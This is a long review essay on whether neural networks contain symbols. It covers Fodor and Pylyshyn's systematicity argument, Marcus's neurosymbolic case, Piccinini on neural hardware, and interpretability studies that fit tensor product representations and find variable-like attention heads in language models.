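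Productivity is the more disputed premise. Rumelhart and McClelland, who built the past-tense network, denied that unlimited capacity was essential to human thought, and pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory. People have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. They also do better on the hard sentences with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in memory and attention rather than in knowledge of the language.

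Systematicity needs no assumption about unlimited capacity, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on it more. They pointed out that someone who learned a language from a huge phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn also bet that animals are systematic. They reasoned that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offered little evidence for this and granted that it was an empirical question.

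A network could avoid symbols with parts by using a feature for each combination of a word and its role. "John loves Mary" would then turn on John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails for longer thoughts, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" turns on the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would remove the confusion, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. And because John-as-subject and John-as-object are separate features, a network could have one without the other, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

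Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a symbol system does not have to store its rules. An engineer can build the rules into the wiring, as in a simple calculator, and only the expressions that the rules act on have to be explicit. On this view, the lack of a rule for adding -ed in Smolensky's past-tense example is not the evidence against symbols that it seemed to be, though a lack of structured expressions would count against them.

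### What minimal symbols contribute

Rosenbloom's definition makes no difference to this argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that every node is a symbol without weakening it. They objected that networks contain only atoms, and the fourth step of the argument is about what atoms cannot explain. In a footnote, they distinguished theories that postulate symbols from theories that postulate symbol systems, and agreed with two other researchers that connectionists refuse to postulate symbol systems.

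Fodor and Pylyshyn require that the parts of a meaningful whole have meanings themselves. Rosenbloom might answer that his networks have composition too, since nodes combine into vectors and links, but neither combination meets this requirement. In the five-node network, the vector (1.0, 0.5) designates "dog", while X1 and X2 designate nothing on their own. The word "Mary", by contrast, makes the same contribution to "John loves Mary" as to "Mary loves John". A link means that one node affects another, whereas the lines in a linguist's diagram of a sentence show which phrases are parts of which.

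The explanatory properties are therefore composition and designation, which Rosenbloom made optional. His hypothesis, the HSSH, is compatible with the further claim that only hybrid symbol systems that contain traditional symbols are capable of human thought.

### Networks with structure, and people without much

Chater and Oaksford's *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), an early reply to this argument, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to implement structured representations in networks. If so, connectionists and their critics could hardly be disagreeing about whether thought has structure.

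This doesn't escape the dilemma by itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of at least one such network, Touretzky's, which reproduced some of Lisp's data structures, and they classed it as an implementation. Chater and Oaksford accepted that description but rejected the assumption that implementation is irrelevant to psychology, which they thought was the real dispute.

One of Chater and Oaksford's arguments concerns speed. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second can have only about 100 steps in sequence. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, so they can't be using a program that repeatedly takes 1 from one number and gives it to the other, which would need a million steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied to the 100-step limit that the firing of neurons might not be the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answered that even a limit 10 or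 100 times higher would exclude many programs. Rosenbloom's argument about 50-millisecond cycles is also based on what a mind can do in the time it has.

Chater and Oaksford's other main argument concerns everyday inference. If Fred walks past the window at nine each morning to buy a newspaper, we expect him to do so today, unless it is Christmas Day, when there are no newspapers, or someone is mugging him. A program that reasons only with explicit symbols seems to need an endless list of such exceptions. They contrasted this with a network by Hinton, in which similar animals have similar patterns of activation. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its weights change in a way that also makes it more likely to conclude that gorillas do, without a programmer supplying a rule. Chater and Oaksford admitted that network models of structured reasoning were at a very early stage.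 Still, their position is closer to Rosenbloom's than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because they thought the numbers underneath the symbols help to explain thought.

The remaining reply is that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), an essay that defends the connectionist view, adults who have just learned something new may generalise it systematically only 70 to 90% of the time. The participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment fall within that range. The essay's author also once taught people some group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry, and they did little better than chance when tested on its general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish mistaken proofs.

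This is good evidence that formal reasoning is hard for people, and it would be surprising if the mind followed every rule of logic exactly. It is weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, which is about *having* thoughts, not reasoning correctly with them. Nobody has found adults who know the words and understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn could also attribute the errors to limited memory and attention, as they did with the sentence about the man, the boy and the girl. But the more errors they explain this way, the less the premise predicts about what people actually do.

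### Variables and learned symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended a related view since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he says that a mind needs variables and operations over them. In y = 3x + 2, the variable x can take any value. If x is 3, y is 11, and the equation works equally well for numbers nobody has tried. P and Q in the tape machine's rule are variables too. Marcus also thinks a mind needs structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" differs from "astronaut rides horse", and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds.

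Unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus wants networks to play a large role. In his view they learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic programs generalise well but do not learn. He therefore favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine the two.

In 2022 Gary Marcus debated systems that combine neural networks with symbolic modules in the magazine *Noema* with Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun wrote that the main question was whether programmers must build in symbol manipulation or whether a network can learn it. They objected to adding a ready-made symbolic module because it is not differentiable. Training adjusts weights in small steps, which it cannot do through a component that jumps from one discrete symbol to another. They held that people invented words,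 maps and rituals to coordinate with one another, and that our inner monologue derives from those public practices.

Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He argued that how a system came to manipulate symbols is a separate question from whether it now uses one mechanism or two. He had never said that symbol manipulation could not be learned, though he thought it unlikely, partly because infants in his laboratory had picked up abstract patterns and extended them to new examples. He also denied that symbols rule out differentiation.

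Marcus is right that how a mechanism arose does not determine what it is. But his point applies only if the network has learned to manipulate symbols internally. Browning and LeCun described the goal of deep learning as symbol-using behaviour "in the world", which a network might achieve with no symbols inside it. Such a network would not be a learned hybrid in Marcus's sense. It would be a hybrid in Rosenbloom's sense, but so would an untrained network. Rosenbloom's definition therefore doesn't address what Marcus, Browning and LeCun were arguing about.

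Marcus read the *Noema* essay as a concession because Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. It was a limited concession, because LeCun has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to *Scientific American*.

### Written notation and code

In 2022 Marcus thought that neural networks neither had symbol manipulation built in nor reliably learned it. One of his examples was Minerva, a language model that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. Language models have since become far better at mathematics. In 2025 several reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 general-purpose models disproved the unit distance conjecture, open for about 80 years, and the Jacobian conjecture, open for almost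 90.

Marcus's response is that the best systems are no longer pure networks. Since 2023 OpenAI's language models have been able to write a program in Python and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter is a symbolic system, so in his view the combination is neurosymbolic. He cites several comparisons:

- ChatGPT, apparently without running code, filled in a small crossword and claimed that one entry was REACT when its letters spelled RCRCT. OpenAI's o3, which used code, produced proper grids.
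- Language models that had to work without code failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, when there were eight rings. Models that could write code did much better.
- Symbolic tools greatly raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a study that compared robot controllers on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with blocks. A network combined with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which it had not seen before, the combined system succeeded 78% of the time, and the neural models failed. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) conclude more generally that making networks larger will not be enough.

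These comparisons show that symbolic tools help, sometimes enormously, but not that intelligence needs them. Accountants also perform better with spreadsheets, which doesn't imply that their brains contain spreadsheets.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* builds this reply into a theory of human thinking. On this view, people are naturally good at recognising patterns and not especially good at logic, so they write symbols down to turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones. To multiply 34 by 27, for example, most of us work out 34 × 7 = 238 and 34 × 20 = 680, write both down and add them to get 918. We can do each step almost at a glance, and writing down the results saves us from having to remember them. With practice we internalise an approximation of the method and can do easy cases without paper. The essay takes this idea from a 1986 chapter by the connectionists,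 and suggests that external symbols may be the main kind that people process. If so, a model that writes and runs a program is doing what people do, and its success does not support the theory that thought itself consists of manipulating symbols.

The essay's best evidence is AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard by reasoning in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. The result improved without the strict symbolic language, the opposite of what Marcus's view would lead us to expect. But the later system still wrote its reasoning in words, which are external symbols too, so neither system shows what a network can do without writing symbols.

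One of Marcus's examples, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, is harder to describe as tool use. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he reports that a central part of it is an ordinary program with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions, inside a deterministic loop. A mathematician decides when to use an algebra program and what to do with the answer, but in Claude Code a program that people designed also controls when the network is called. We could compare this program to an office's procedures, which direct the staff without being part of their minds. Even so, the system that does the work includes the procedures, and the PSSH is a claim about whole systems. On that reading, Marcus's evidence supports the PSSH, but not a language of thought in the network.

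External notation also does not explain Fodor and Pylyshyn's original example, because people can think that the girl loves John without writing anything down. Connectionists could reply that spoken language is a public symbol system too, and that children become systematic by internalising it. Whether this is right depends largely on whether animals and infants, who have no language, are also systematic. If they are, as Fodor and Pylyshyn bet, systematicity must come from somewhere else.

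### Neural hardware

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons could not refute their theory, because neurons only implement the mind's symbols. Piccinini argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that such facts do refute it. Between a program and a computer's physical parts is the architecture, which consists of processors and memory and the way they are organised. An engineer can build the same architecture from vacuum tubes or microchips, but a device with no parts that act as logic gates cannot be a standard digital computer or run its programs. Similarly, the brain can use a certain kind of symbol only if its neurons form an architecture that can process it.

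The classical language of thought, as Piccinini defines it, requires digital symbols. These are states of a limited number of types, which the system can reliably tell apart and string together in a definite order, like the letters in a line of print. Some versions also require a memory separate from the processors, or programs stored in that memory. Piccinini thinks the brain meets none of these requirements. Its signals are typically graded, and it processes them in ways that depend on much more than their syntax. The brain sorts things into categories, such as walking, jogging and running, but it can do this with graded signals.

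A more modest version of this view is still defensible. When people speak and listen, their brain activity mirrors some of the structure of the sentences, and many people experience some of their thoughts as inner speech. Piccinini concludes that some neural representations are language-like, but that the brain encodes them in graded form and processes them by ordinary neural computation. He thinks the evidence supports language-like representations only for something close to inner speech in humans, a much narrower claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

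He also answers the argument from systematicity. Even if some kinds of network cannot explain systematicity, he argues, other non-classical systems might, and he cites Lake and Baroni's transformer as evidence that they can. This is a fair criticism of the inference to a classical architecture. But Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether the transformer had come to implement a symbol system, and nobody can answer that from its behaviour alone.

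Piccinini considers the objection that the organised activity of neurons might amount to a digital symbol system at a higher level, even if the neurons themselves are graded and noisy. The neurons would then be like a computer running a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a different computer. He replies that a virtual machine needs stored instructions, numbered memory locations and a processor to fetch from them. The objection therefore assumes the architecture whose existence is in dispute.

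The reply succeeds against virtual machines in the programmer's sense, but it is less convincing against the looser idea that groups of neurons settle into a few stable states that function as distinct symbols for the rest of the brain. A computer chip is digital in this way, since small differences in voltage do not affect the output of its circuits. Whether any part of the brain does something similar is an empirical question. Piccinini's evidence that neural signals are graded makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

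His conclusion would damage the PSSH more than the HSSH. If people think without digital symbols, the best example of general intelligence is not a symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Rosenbloom's hybrid symbols can carry graded numbers, so the same finding does not threaten his hypothesis. It also does not settle whether artificial networks have symbols, since they might develop structured symbols in training whether or not brains have them.

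## The view that trained networks build symbol structures

If artificial networks develop structured symbols in training, we should not expect to find them in single nodes. McCoy, working with Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, looked for them in whole vectors of activations. They hypothesize that a vector can represent "dogs chase cats" as an arrangement of parts, even though no single node represents dogs or the subject of a sentence. These would be symbols in the traditional sense because they could be combined with one another.

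Testing the hypothesis requires an exact account of how a list of numbers could represent a symbol structure. Smolensky published one in 1990, two years after he argued that networks compute below the level of symbols.

### Tensor product representations

Suppose the vector (1, 2) stands for "dogs" and (3, 1) for "cats". The simplest way to encode a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words, but then "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same code, because the two animal vectors add up to (4, 3) in either order. Cognitive scientists call the problem of tying each word to its position the binding problem. A network could solve it with a separate feature for every word in every position, such as dogs-as-subject, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that this doesn't explain systematicity, the fact that people who understand one of these sentences also understand the other.

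A tensor product representation (TPR) instead gives each position a vector of its own. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as "dogs", in roles, such as subject. As Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, defines it, one binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The sum of these products over all the pairs represents the structure. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "dogs chase cats" then works out as follows:

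| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Bind "dogs" to subject | 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) | 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) |
| Bind "cats" to object | 3 × (1, 1) = (3, 3) | 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) |
| Add the two | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |

A network could hold the result as activations of 4, 3, 3 and 1 on four nodes. For "cats chase dogs" the activations would be 4, 1, 3 and 2.

Unbinding recovers a filler by combining each row of the sum with a vector that gives 1 when combined with that filler's role and 0 when combined with any other role. Combining two vectors means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For the subject, (1, −1) works because it gives 1 with the subject role (1, 0) and 1 − 1 = 0 with the object role (1, 1). Combining it with the two rows of the sum gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is (1, 2), the vector for "dogs". For the object, (0, 1) works and gives (3, 1), the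 vector for "cats".

Exact unbinding requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. If the object role had been (2, 0), twice the subject role, the two fillers could not have been recovered separately. Adding a third role, for the verb, would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

The first activation, 4, is 1 from "dogs" plus 3 from "cats", so it doesn't represent either word alone. But "dogs" has the same vector in both sentences, which is roughly what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from the parts of a thought. A filler can also be a whole structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. Nesting makes the vectors longer, because a position two levels down needs a role vector of four numbers instead of two, and one three levels down needs eight.

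Smolensky also studied what a network could do with such a vector without unbinding it. To turn "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs", a network can keep the first number in each row and replace the second with the first minus the second. The rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) become (4, 1) and (3, 2), which encode "cats chase dogs". One layer of weighted sums can do this without retrieving either word. Smolensky proved that a class of operations on tree-shaped structures can work this way, so that symbolic functions are computed "but not by symbolic computation". Newell and Simon's algebra program, by contrast, has to find the X-term before it can subtract it.

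### Latent symbols

Monner and Reggia (2013) made an early search for such structures in a trained network in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*. They were responding to researchers who said that their own network behaved systematically without implementing a symbol system. Monner and Reggia suspected that it did implement one, with latent symbols that existed only in the patterns the network had learned and were not visible in its design.

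Monner and Reggia tested the idea on a network of their own. It received a description of two to four coloured objects, then a sentence such as "the small pyramids are on the blue block" as a string of speech sounds, and had to answer questions about which objects the sentence meant. The trained networks answered every question correctly on about 95 of 100 new trials, while untrained ones never answered any correctly. Monner and Reggia then cut the network from more than 350,000 connections to fewer than 130,000 without a significant loss of accuracy. The smaller network bound patterns by multiplying them and combined them by adding, much as a TPR does.

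This is good evidence that one network learned such a scheme, but little evidence about the rival network, which they had not analysed. The analysis also depended on details of their design, so it was hard to repeat on other kinds of network.

### Replacing vectors with an equation

McCoy and his co-authors use a method that works on any kind of network, which they call DISCOVER. They illustrate it with a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. They then try to imitate the encoder with this equation, in which each f is a filler vector and each r a role vector:

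vector = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₙ⊗rₙ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for binding. W is a table of weights that stretches and rotates the sum into a vector of the right size, and b shifts that vector. Training finds the values of f, r, W and b that bring the equation's vectors closest to the encoder's. The researchers then feed the equation's vectors to the network's own decoder and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

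Someone has to decide beforehand what the roles are. For the letter M in the list Q M Z C, McCoy tried five possibilities:

- M is second from the left.
- M is third from the right.
- M has one letter before it and two after it, which combines the first two.
- M is between Q and Z.
- M is somewhere in the list.

With the combined roles, the equation was at least 99.98% accurate for each of the ten copies of the network that the researchers trained. Counting from the right did nearly as well. Counting from the left did badly, as one might expect in a network that has to start with the last letter, and the role that ignored position did very badly. These failures show that the equation cannot imitate just anything. Having more numbers to adjust does not explain the success either, since the scheme based on neighbouring letters had 729 roles and still did worse than the combined scheme, which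 had 21.

McCoy repeated the experiment with four kinds of network, including transformers and plain feedforward networks of the kind Rosenbloom analysed, on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it and interleaving its two ends. The combined roles averaged above 99% accuracy in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task. The lowest average, 97.3%, came from a transformer whose design made it compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it.

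When the networks instead learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order does not matter, the role that ignored position worked well. So networks seem to encode positions when a task depends on them, rather than because of how they are built.

### Language models

In every layer, a language model has one vector per word or punctuation mark, but no single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy guessed that the vector for a full stop sums up what came before, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. In seven language models, the decoder recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and it usually recovered more than 85% of lists of nouns. With suitable roles, the decoder worked about as well on vectors from the equation as on the real ones.

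For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This suggests that the vector for a full stop mostly records word order, which is less structure than a linguist's tree diagram shows.

These results show that the structure is present, but not that the language models use it, because the decoder was a new network. In a further experiment, McCoy had one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, do arithmetic, judge syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs and change sentences in three ways, for instance from active to passive. McCoy replaced the model's vectors for every word of the problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors from the equation, and the model itself then wrote its answer from those.

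The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object", and each word's vector had to include the words before it as well as the word itself. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Each layer and task needed its own trained equation, so no single formula covers the whole model.

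### Editing part of a vector

If a vector is a sum of parts, it should be possible to replace one part with another. Changing the object of "dogs chase cats" from "cats" to "dogs" means subtracting the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) from the sum and adding (1, 1) and (2, 2). All four activations change, from 4, 3, 3 and 1 to 2, 1, 4 and 2, even though only one word changes.

McCoy made 31 types of edit of this kind to GPT-OSS's own vectors, and the model then answered as if it had received the edited problem 90.3% of the time on average. For example, replacing the 3 with an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed only the position of a word or clause. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model respond as if it had read "The polite economists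 stopped the tourists", and moving adjectives worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a relative clause was harder because a verb sometimes had to change from singular to plural, but it worked 95.8% of the time.

Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace that word. Moving a word also required editing the vectors of the words after it, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure over many places in the text.

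The edits are better evidence than the full replacements. The equation calculates its vectors from the correct words and positions, so a full replacement could supply information that the model had lost or never had. An edit leaves most of the model's own vector in place, and it works only if the model uses the part that changes.

### Combinations the equation has not seen

The equation could still succeed in an uninteresting way if a network stored a separate vector for "C in third place", unrelated to its vectors for C in other places, because a flexible enough equation could learn all these pairs one by one. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised this arrangement.

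To rule out the possibility that the network had memorised a separate vector for each pair of letter and position, McCoy left some pairs out of the equation's training, for instance by excluding every list with C in third place, and then tested the equation on lists that contained them. If the network builds "C in third place" from a vector for C and a vector for third place, the equation can learn the first vector from lists with C elsewhere and the second from lists with other letters in third place. If the network has memorised a vector for the pair, the equation can't learn that vector from other pairs.

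Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the equation has never been given A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. It can place M, Q and W. If the network stores each letter-position pair separately, the order of the other three letters can only be guessed. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the guess is right a sixth of the time. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 1 in 24 for four pairs.

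The equation beat this baseline for nearly every network, including the language models, and often by a wide margin. The exceptions were GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and a standard transformer that interleaved lists. McCoy also ran the test on networks whose internal workings were already known. The equation worked for unfamiliar pairs when the network combined fillers and roles systematically, and failed when it did not. This is the most convincing part of the study because it tests the property over which Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with the connectionists.

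However, this tests how the networks store combinations they have seen, not whether they can handle new ones. Only the equation had not been given C in third place; the networks had already seen it there. McCoy acknowledges that networks are often poor at new combinations. In one earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. He suggests that training may shape the vectors only for combinations that occur in the data. A network could then have compositional vectors without the systematic abilities that those vectors are supposed to explain.

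### What the equation leaves out

McCoy and his co-authors acknowledge three limits of their method. The first is that the experimenter supplies the roles. Before the equation can be applied, a program written by the researchers has to work out the grammar of the sentence to give "polite" the role "adjective of the object", and working out grammar is a good part of what makes language hard.

The second limit is that the equation may include information that the network doesn't represent. An equation with roles that count positions from both ends would still fit well to a network that counts only from the left, because the equation need not use the extra information.

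The method also does not explain how a network produces its vectors. McCoy compares the study to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. He doesn't claim that networks multiply filler vectors by role vectors, and most networks have no built-in way to do so. Other schemes also put structures into vectors, including the one that Monner and Reggia found. All the main ones are special cases of this equation, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

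Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of equation to simple sentences in several models. In models designed to turn a sentence into one vector, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the activations. In ordinary language models, where they used the vector for the full stop, it accounted for at least 60%, so a good deal of what is in those vectors may have nothing to do with roles and fillers. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the equation fits these vectors less well because they were not trained to represent a sentence.

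The equation explains why some older methods work. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a fact such as the subject of a sentence from a network's activations. Zhang and McCoy point out that the probe performs the same calculation as unbinding.

### Attention heads and variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied processing, which McCoy leaves out. They gave Meta's Llama3-70B three-word sequences that followed one of two rules. In ABA the third word repeats the first ("dog cat dog"), and in ABB it repeats the second ("cat dog dog"). After two complete examples, the model saw the first two words of another and had to supply the third. It was right 95% of the time. The words were random, so associations between them could not help. Marcus and his colleagues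 had used rules like these in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols.

Yang and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information from one word's vector to another's. They found three kinds that seemed to work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words of an example and mark the third word as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches.
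- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the marks in the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that is the A or the B of the unfinished example and output it.

If the unfinished example is "sun tree", the last step yields "sun" under ABA and "tree" under ABB.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between two runs of the model. "Dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog" both end in "dog", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. If a head's output at that position carries only the word, copying it from one run to the other should make no difference. If it carries the A or B, the model should switch to the other rule. For a fairly small set of heads, copying had the predicted effect. Switching off the heads of any one kind, starting with the most influential, quickly reduced the probability of the right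 answer to zero. Switching off the least influential heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were off.

The A and B are variables of the kind Marcus thought a mind needs, and nobody had built them into the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the mechanism as a learned form of variable binding. But Yang and colleagues say the model probably only approximates variable binding. The outputs of the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular words, which a true variable would not.

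### A partial replication

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller networks from scratch on the same two rules. Webb had also worked on the Llama study. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds of head. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last position so that the output layer produced the right word. The three-stage mechanism is therefore not the only way to solve the problem, and may not be the usual one.

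The study also measured when symbolic mechanisms appear. Li and Webb took the average vector at the third word under each rule, swapped one average for the other, and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate.

| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
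| Number of different words | 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

The networks with 100 words and two rules had a low flip rate but still solved new problems of the familiar kind by relying on statistics about the words. When each word had appeared only as an A or only as a B in training, and the researchers then swapped these roles, such networks failed, whereas networks trained on a large vocabulary did not. This confirms that correct answers alone don't show whether a network has symbols. With much longer training, the networks with small vocabularies eventually developed high flip rates too.

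The design of the network mattered much less. A feedforward network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It took about twice as many training steps as the transformer, and Li and Webb don't yet know how it implements the mechanism.

The task gives both studies a weakness. With two rules, the third word is an A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a vector that flips the answer might encode "this word is a B" or merely "the second rule applies". Touretzky and Pomerleau would call the latter a signal, since it would be a switch with two settings that doesn't combine with anything.

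Other work suggests that language models handle bindings less neatly than a symbolic program would. Given "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam" and a question about Bob, a program would look up Bob's entry. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that language models use a mixture of three methods. One retrieves the food from the second group because Bob is in that group, another uses Bob's name, and the third uses a direct pointer to "jam". The position-based method becomes unreliable as the number of groups grows, whereas a program's lookup would work the same way for any number of groups.

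Griffiths and colleagues report a similar weakness in a mechanism that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The mechanism fails when the wording changes slightly.

### Symbols or a description that fits

A sceptic could say that all these studies fit a symbolic description to a network from outside, and that with enough freedom one can fit such a description to any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) supports this worry with a proof that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep network if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

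McCoy's equation does not have this freedom. It can only add and multiply, it failed with most of the wrong roles, and it usually predicted pairs that were not used to fit it. The remedy in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is to allow only linear matchings where there is reason to think the network encodes information linearly. That seems reasonable for language models so far, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But it also cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and stored them in a clearly non-linear way, so McCoy's equation may not suit every network, even on a task close to his.

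The sceptic has a stronger case about what the networks do with these structures. By Newell and Simon's standards, the evidence for composition is good, and there is some evidence for designation, since changing the pattern for 3 to the pattern for 8 changes the model's answer. But a symbol system also has processes that create, copy and modify its expressions. In McCoy's experiments, the researchers subtracted and added the patterns themselves. The heads in Llama3-70B are the best candidates for such processes, but the evidence for them comes from a single task with two rules.

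The parts of a vector also differ from the parts of Fodor and Pylyshyn's expressions. On their tape, "A and B" contains a mark for A that the machine can find and copy. The activations 4, 3, 3 and 1 contain no mark for "dogs", and a network can swap the subject and object without ever producing one. Someone who thinks a symbol must be an item that the machine itself handles would say the network has no traditional symbols, only vectors from which we can calculate them.

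McCoy and his co-authors take a middle position, which they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's 1988 paper. They reject both the idea that networks let us do without symbols and the claim that a network can succeed only by implementing a symbol system. In their view, networks approximate symbol systems and would match them exactly only in some limit, perhaps unlimited training or zero noise. The position is hard to test because they leave open which limit it is.

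Their most striking evidence for it comes from the complicated sentences. The decoder that reconstructed sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the equation's. McCoy concludes that the real vectors are a noisy version of an ideal symbolic structure. That may be so, but the equation also had the advantage of starting from the sentence itself, so it would have restored any word the model's vector had lost. A failed edit is similarly ambiguous, since either the network's structure or the researchers' description of it could be at fault.

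McCoy acknowledges that the evidence covers only tasks that a short program could do perfectly. Most uses of language are not like that, and networks do far better at them than any known symbolic program. Nobody has yet measured whether networks use the same structures for them, or how much those structures contribute to their performance.

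## Whether network units are distinct, indecomposable atoms

The structures that McCoy found are patterns over many nodes. Rosenbloom's claim is about single nodes, and it holds whether or not networks build such patterns, provided that each node is an atom, meaning that it is distinct from other atoms and can't be divided into smaller ones. He says little in defence of either property, and both are less straightforward than they look.

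### Swapping two nodes

The five-node network worked through earlier has two inner nodes, A and B, and outputs 0.6 for "dog". Suppose we swap all of A's incoming and outgoing weights with B's. A now computes 0.3, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.0, and B computes 0.6, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.5. The output is still 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the outputs for all other inputs are unchanged too.

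Now suppose we swap only the outgoing weights. A still computes 0.6 but passes it on with a weight of 1.0, and B passes on its 0.3 with a weight of 0.5. The output is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, which the decoder no longer pairs with "bone".

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the full exchange doesn't change what a network computes in any layer whose nodes all apply the same function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts these rearrangements by multiplying together the number of possible orderings of each inner layer. Rosenbloom's word network has two inner layers of three nodes each, so 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements compute the same thing. A layer of ten nodes, like the one in Berkeley's logic network, has 3,628,800 possible orderings. The input and output nodes can't be rearranged this way, because the encoding and decoding outside the network determine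 which node is which.

Only its wiring makes A the node it is. A remark by Fodor and Pylyshyn, which Rosenbloom quotes with approval, seems to make this problem worse. They wrote that node labels are "not part of the causal structure" of a connectionist machine, meaning labels such as "A&B", which have parts even though the nodes they label have none. Changing these labels doesn't affect how the machine behaves, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape does affect how that machine behaves.

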